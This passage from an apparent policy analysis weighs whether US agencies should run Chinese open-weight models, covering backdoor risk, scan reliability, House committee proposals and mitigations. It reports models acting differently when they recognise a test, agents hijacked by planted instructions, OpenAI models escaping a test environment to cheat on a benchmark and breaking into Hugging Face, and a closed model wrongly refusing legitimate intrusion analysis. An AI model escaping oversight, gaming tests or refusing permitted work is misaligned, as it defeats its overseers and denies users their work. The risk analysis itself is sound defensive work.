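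For an agency, the ordinary rate of serious flaws may matter more than the increase when a prompt mentions Tibet. If almost one program in five has a serious flaw without that mention, the agency needs to review all the code the model writes. That review would also catch many of the additional flaws, whatever caused them.

### Sorting the findings

The table lists the most likely cause of each finding about behaviour. It omits results on general ability and price because they don't show whether a model is safe to use.

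| Finding | Most likely cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek agents followed planted instructions | Weak safety training | Ordinary attacks worked, and GLM-5.2 resisted similar ones |
| DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave in to a common jailbreak | Weak safety training | Anyone could use the jailbreak |
| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped to develop cyberattacks | Weak safety training, or the developer's choice to allow it | The help required no special condition |
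| Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards | Weak safety training | The same kind of weakness appeared in other models |
| GLM-5.3 ignored instructions | Probably weak training | Nothing reported ties it to a hidden condition |
| DeepSeek and Kimi models repeated party positions | Censorship | The subjects are ones that China is known to censor |
| R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong | Censorship | R1 planned the code, then declined |
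| R1 wrote less secure code for a system in Tibet | Probably a side effect of censorship | The effect was modest and followed censored subjects |

None of the findings counts as a deliberate trigger. That classification is least certain for the Tibet result, because a developer could in principle train a weak effect on purpose, hoping it would pass for an accident. However, no evidence favours that explanation, and it would be an inefficient way to attack.

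### Whether anyone has found a backdoor

No public source appears to have documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model by early December 2026. Researchers have planted backdoors in copies of Qwen and DeepSeek models for experiments, and criminals have uploaded tampered files with "Qwen" in their names, but neither is evidence about what Alibaba or DeepSeek released.

The government has made CAISI, now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), responsible for assessing foreign systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The centre's published findings on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu models include no backdoor. But its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the most detailed of its 2026 evaluations, included no test for one, so the lack of a finding there is almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

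A clean result should reassure an agency more if the test was likely to catch a backdoor. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has one. If a scan that catches half of all backdoors and never raises false alarms finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.6 per cent. If the testers measured only jailbreaks and programming skill, it stays very close to 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows what share of realistic backdoors today's scanners would catch, particularly in models as large as R1.

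Testing a model on more ordinary prompts helps find only the faults that appear in ordinary use. If a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen prompts without giving a harmful answer, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it would give one to fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. This estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, such as those that contain a rare trigger.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Neo Research, an AI safety laboratory in Singapore, put several Chinese models in fictional situations that seemed to threaten their goals or continued operation. Some identified the situation as a test and changed their answers, according to MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent for test awareness. This is another reason to be careful when a test finds no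 problems, though it does not show that anyone planted the behaviour.

The lack of a finding is evidence against crude backdoors. Many companies and researchers use these models every day, and anyone with enough computing power can keep testing the weights after release. If a common English word made R1 insert malware into its code, someone would probably have noticed by now. CrowdStrike detected a rise of only eight percentage points after guessing which subjects to try. A rare trigger aimed at one organisation could still go unnoticed for years.

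Officials may know more about Chinese models than the public does. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and their report has a classified annex. The Department of Homeland Security also relied on unpublished evidence for its order against DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot tell whether the annex or the unpublished evidence includes evidence of a backdoor. An authorizing official who cannot see that material has to treat a backdoor in Chinese weights as possible but unproven.

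## How much should country of origin count?

An authorizing official can't rule out a backdoor in a model's weights, whether the model is Chinese or American. Country of origin may still be evidence of which is more likely to have one. The official could weigh origin alongside the supplier's other qualities, as NIST suggests, or an agency could refuse every model from a given country without examining any. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees recommended refusing all Chinese models.

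### What the House committees recommended

Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published their report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they want to bar models developed in China from federal systems and federal contractors' work, with only limited waivers, and to stop critical infrastructure operators from using them for high-risk tasks. The mandatory federal bans on Chinese AI now in force cover only DeepSeek and companies linked to it. Under the representatives' proposal, the inspection office would need a waiver to run Qwen even on its disconnected network.

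The ban is one of 12 recommendations. The others include an American open-weight AI initiative, a standard for model provenance, an AI bill of materials, and systematic government evaluation of Chinese models. A provenance standard would also help an agency worried about a tampered copy of Llama.

The security argument is mainly in the report's fifth finding, that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave. The chairmen cite research in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned sensitive subjects, and assessments that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Someone cut that model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

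This evidence doesn't justify a ban on every Chinese model. The insecure code is probably a side effect of censorship. A similar study by the consulting firm Booz Allen also did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The cyberattack results are about what criminals can do with Zhipu's model. The chairmen's example from South Korea is also about criminal use. An attacker broke into several large banks in September and October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models the banks could use would not have stopped that attacker.

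### Arguments for using origin

A Chinese developer may have to do what its government asks. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that China's National Intelligence Law applies to companies that give their model weights away as well as those that host their models.

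The Commerce Department has already prohibited Kaspersky's antivirus software on similar grounds. In June 2024 it found that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, which made the software's privileged access to users' systems an unacceptable risk, however well it worked. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, suggests that Commerce could treat developers such as Moonshot the same way.

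The Kaspersky comparison fits DeepSeek's API or an AI agent with wide permissions well, but it fits weights on a disconnected machine poorly. Antivirus software can inspect almost everything on a computer, and its maker updates it constantly. Alibaba cannot update a copy of Qwen that it cannot reach. Chinese officials who wanted to use that copy against an agency would have had to order changes to the model before its release, probably without knowing which agencies would use it or what for.

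The developers' ties to the Chinese state are another kind of evidence. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that US security agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns. That knowledge would not show that the government controlled them. According to IANS, the House committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. If the Chinese military runs the same weights as everyone else, a backdoor in them would endanger its own systems, although a developer could give it a clean copy.

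Officials also can't count on testing to find a backdoor in either an American or a Chinese model. The unreliability of testing therefore makes country of origin more useful only if Chinese developers are more likely to plant a backdoor.

Excluding developers by name is easy to administer. A contracting officer can check the name in minutes, while a proper test takes expertise and computing power that a small office may not have. A firm rule also stops buyers from choosing the cheapest model without regard to its risks. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to reduce their initial costs.

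But a model's name is easy to check only if the model hasn't been renamed, and the chairmen acknowledge that tracing renamed models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Even equipment has been hard to remove. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* that Chinese telecommunications firms had kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns.

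A wider rule would catch more of the renamed models, but Fedasiuk warns that it could also cover thousands of derived models whose makers have no connection to China's security services. Exclusion would also no longer be easy, because someone would have to trace each product back to the models it was built from.

### Whether dependence is hard to undo

The chairmen's other main argument is that the government should act before Chinese models become too common to remove. They compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Seven senators made the same comparison when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models,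 according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Chinese developers can also change their terms once customers depend on their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to AI models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

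But replacing a model is usually easier than replacing the radio on a cell tower. DoorDash's six-month estimate applied to one model built into a larger system, and the company said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Weights already downloaded also keep working if the developer withdraws later versions. The inspection office could swap Qwen for another summariser after repeating its test on 200 reports. An agency whose case-management system depended on one model's quirks would have much more trouble, and should test a replacement before it needs one.

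### Arguments against using origin

Restricting models by their developer's country does not stop outsiders from poisoning public web pages or uploading altered copies of a model to a hub. Fedasiuk, who takes the threat from China seriously, writes that the difficulty of auditing AI's supply chain is "not about China, but about AI as a technology". This risk is a reason to check every model, but it does not make all developers equally trustworthy, because a Chinese developer may also face orders from Beijing.

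Supporters of open weights argue that users can examine the models and keep them under their own control. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, says that a broad community of researchers can find and fix vulnerabilities in open models. Its signers include Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and CrowdStrike, whose researchers had found the Tibet effect in R1. By 2 August it had 235 corporate signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter doesn't mention China, but its signers oppose premature restrictions on open models. They also concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

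The argument is right about isolation, which works whether or not anyone understands the weights. It is weaker on inspection, because researchers can have every number in a model and still not find its trigger. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that HiddenLayer, a specialist company, examined DeepSeek-R1 closely and found no evidence of a country-specific backdoor. That should lower an official's estimate of the risk a little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's response to the letter, he wrote that rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. He also said that Anthropic does not advocate banning open-weight models as a category.

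A developer that plants a backdoor in public weights also gives the evidence to everyone who downloads them. Fedasiuk puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. If a researcher found a deliberate backdoor in one of them, even years later, Alibaba could lose much of its foreign business. A spy agency would probably prefer a hosted service, where the developer can change the answers for one customer without leaving a copy for others to study.

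The risk of exposure makes a crude backdoor unlikely, but one with a rare trigger might never be discovered. If it were, the developer could blame poisoned web text, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. A government might also decide that compromising one important target was worth the damage to a company's reputation.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* opposes different rules for models from different countries. It argues that the government should test all models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for the risk that they escape human control. Chinese models that passed could enter the American market on the same terms as any others. The article says it is "a smokescreen for protectionism" to claim that Chinese open models are too risky but American ones are not.

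None of those three tests looks for a backdoor, so a model could pass them all and still contain one. A federal agency is also a customer, so it can reasonably be choosier about what runs on its own computers than a regulator is about what companies may sell to the public. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* takes a middle position, proposing that the government test first and then restrict particular models, developers or uses. It opposes a rushed ban because businesses and allies would see one without published evidence as arbitrary. But it lists backdoors among the things that testers can measure, which is too optimistic about today's scanners.

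### An example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agency is choosing between models from two developers, A and B. It thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that A has planted a backdoor in its model and a 1 in 1,000 chance that B has. A scan catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones.

It is easiest to see what a clean result means by imagining 100,000 models with each level of risk.

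| | Models like A's | Models like B's |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 1,000 | 100 |
| Backdoored models that pass the scan | 100 | 10 |
| Clean models that pass the scan | 94,050 | 94,905 |
| Chance that a model that passed has a backdoor | 0.11% | 0.011% |

Passing the scan cuts both risks to roughly a tenth of what they were, so A's model is still about ten times as likely as B's to have a backdoor. An official who was more worried about A before the scan should still be more worried about A after both models pass.

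More testing could make up for the difference. If A's model also passed a second, equally good scan whose errors were independent of the first's, its risk would fall to about 0.011 per cent, the same as B's after one scan. Real scanners' errors may not be independent, since a backdoor that evades one scanner could evade another for the same reason.

The difference could also grow, because a government that ordered a backdoor would presumably want one that was hard to detect. If the scan caught only half of A's backdoors but still caught 90 per cent of B's, A's model would be about 50 times as likely as B's to contain a backdoor after a clean result.

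A flag from the scan would be far from proof of a backdoor. About 15 per cent of flagged models like A's would have one, and under 2 per cent of flagged models like B's. The agency would need to investigate before accusing either developer.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the starting numbers, and no public data establish the tenfold gap between A and B. Estimating how often developers in each country plant backdoors would require a record of confirmed cases, and no such record seems to exist. China's intelligence law is a reason to give a Chinese developer the higher number, but it does not establish whether that number should be twice or a hundred times as high.

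### What the model can reach

The damage a backdoor could do matters as much as the chance that one exists. The inspection office's disconnected summariser can only write summaries, but a coding agent that can change an agency's software could add a security hole to a system that thousands of people use.

Suppose a backdoored summariser would cause $50,000 of damage through missed or misdirected inspections, and a backdoored coding agent would cause $50 million. These figures are also invented. Multiplying the damage by the chance of a backdoor after one clean scan gives an average loss for each combination:

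| | Model from A | Model from B |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected summariser | $53 | $5 |
| Agent that can change code | $53,000 | $5,300 |

The agent built on B's model poses 100 times the risk of the summariser built on A's, even though B is the more trustworthy developer. A rule based only on origin would allow the agent and bar the summariser.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much origin should count. For the summariser, choosing B over A saves about $48 on average, which is less than the cost of an hour spent comparing the two models. For the coding agent, it saves about $48,000, which is a good reason to choose B if its model can do the job, and to demand much more evidence before accepting A's model.

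Averages can mislead when the worst case is catastrophic, and an official might pay far more than $48,000 to avoid a small chance of losing a critical system. The summariser could also lead to deaths if it left a brake defect out of a report and nobody checked. The office should therefore estimate the damage from how its staff use the summaries, as well as from what the software can access.

Country of origin matters more for a hosted service. An agency can decide against sending personnel files to a server in China without estimating the chance of a hidden backdoor.

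### What exclusion costs

Agencies that exclude Chinese models lose access to some of the best models they can run on their own machines. The top American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, concluded in a brief that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with matching Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8 model as an agent.

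A China-only rule would still leave agencies plenty of alternatives. *Regulate, Don't Ban* lists developers whose open-weight models would remain available, including Nvidia, Google, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines, the Allen Institute for AI and France's Mistral. OpenAI and Meta have also released open-weight models. Agencies can also use closed American models, which remain the strongest available. The loss would therefore be greatest for work that needs both a very capable model and full control of the machine it runs on.

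A ranking also matters little for simple work. The tenth-ranked model may summarise inspection reports as well as the first, and the office could check by running both on its 200 test reports. If the American model made slightly more mistakes, inspectors would have to decide whether those mistakes mattered more than a small difference in the chance of a backdoor.

Price is harder to judge because the weights are free in either case, but a less efficient model may need more computing power for the same work. The chairmen accept that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands", and their first group of recommendations is about building one. Until one exists, a ban would leave agencies with open-weight models that fall short on price or performance, whether or not it improved security.

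Replacing a Chinese model could make a system less secure in one respect. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 withstood hijacking attacks for longer than the other open-weight models. An agency that replaced it with an American model that was easier to hijack would lower the chance of a backdoor but raise the chance that a hostile email took control of its AI agent. For a system that reads outside messages all day, the hijacking risk may well be greater than the backdoor risk.

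Defenders sometimes need a model that will examine an attack. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model misclassified the request as hacking and refused. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to a Lawfare article that opposes an outright ban, GLM-5.2 did work in hours that would usually take days, without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

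A federal security team could do the same today, because the existing mandatory bans don't cover Zhipu. Under the House committees' proposal, it would need a waiver, which would be difficult to apply for in the middle of an attack. The government could approve such models for emergency use in advance. It could also arrange for security teams to use American models without the filters that blocked Hugging Face's request.

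### Other ways to reduce the risk

Isolation is most cost-effective when a system does not need the internet. A coding agent is less useful in isolation because it may have to download software or work with other systems.

An agency can instead limit the agent's outgoing traffic to a short list of approved addresses. If a backdoor made the agent try to fetch a program from an attacker's server, the request would fail. The limit would not stop the agent from writing insecure code, so a person or a separate tool would still have to review its changes before anyone used them. An attacker might also send data through an approved site. These controls work just as well on American models.

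Testing before acceptance, as SR-5(2) requires, can catch ordinary faults and some backdoors, but it is expensive if every office does its own. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Its author recalls that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. A small agency could use such results to decide which models to test itself, if they were published before it had to choose.

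Agencies should not assume that an American cloud company has done the testing for them. According to the same article, Microsoft now says it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese models, and leaves that to the customer. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Liability would give hosts a strong reason to test. But no host could honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so many might stop offering Chinese models.

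Vendors could also disclose their base models, which would make most of these measures easier to apply. Fedasiuk proposes letting customers find out where a base model was trained and where their data goes, but concedes that many buyers would ignore the information if the product was cheap. A federal agency can avoid this problem by making disclosure a condition of the contract and refusing any product whose vendor will not name the base model.
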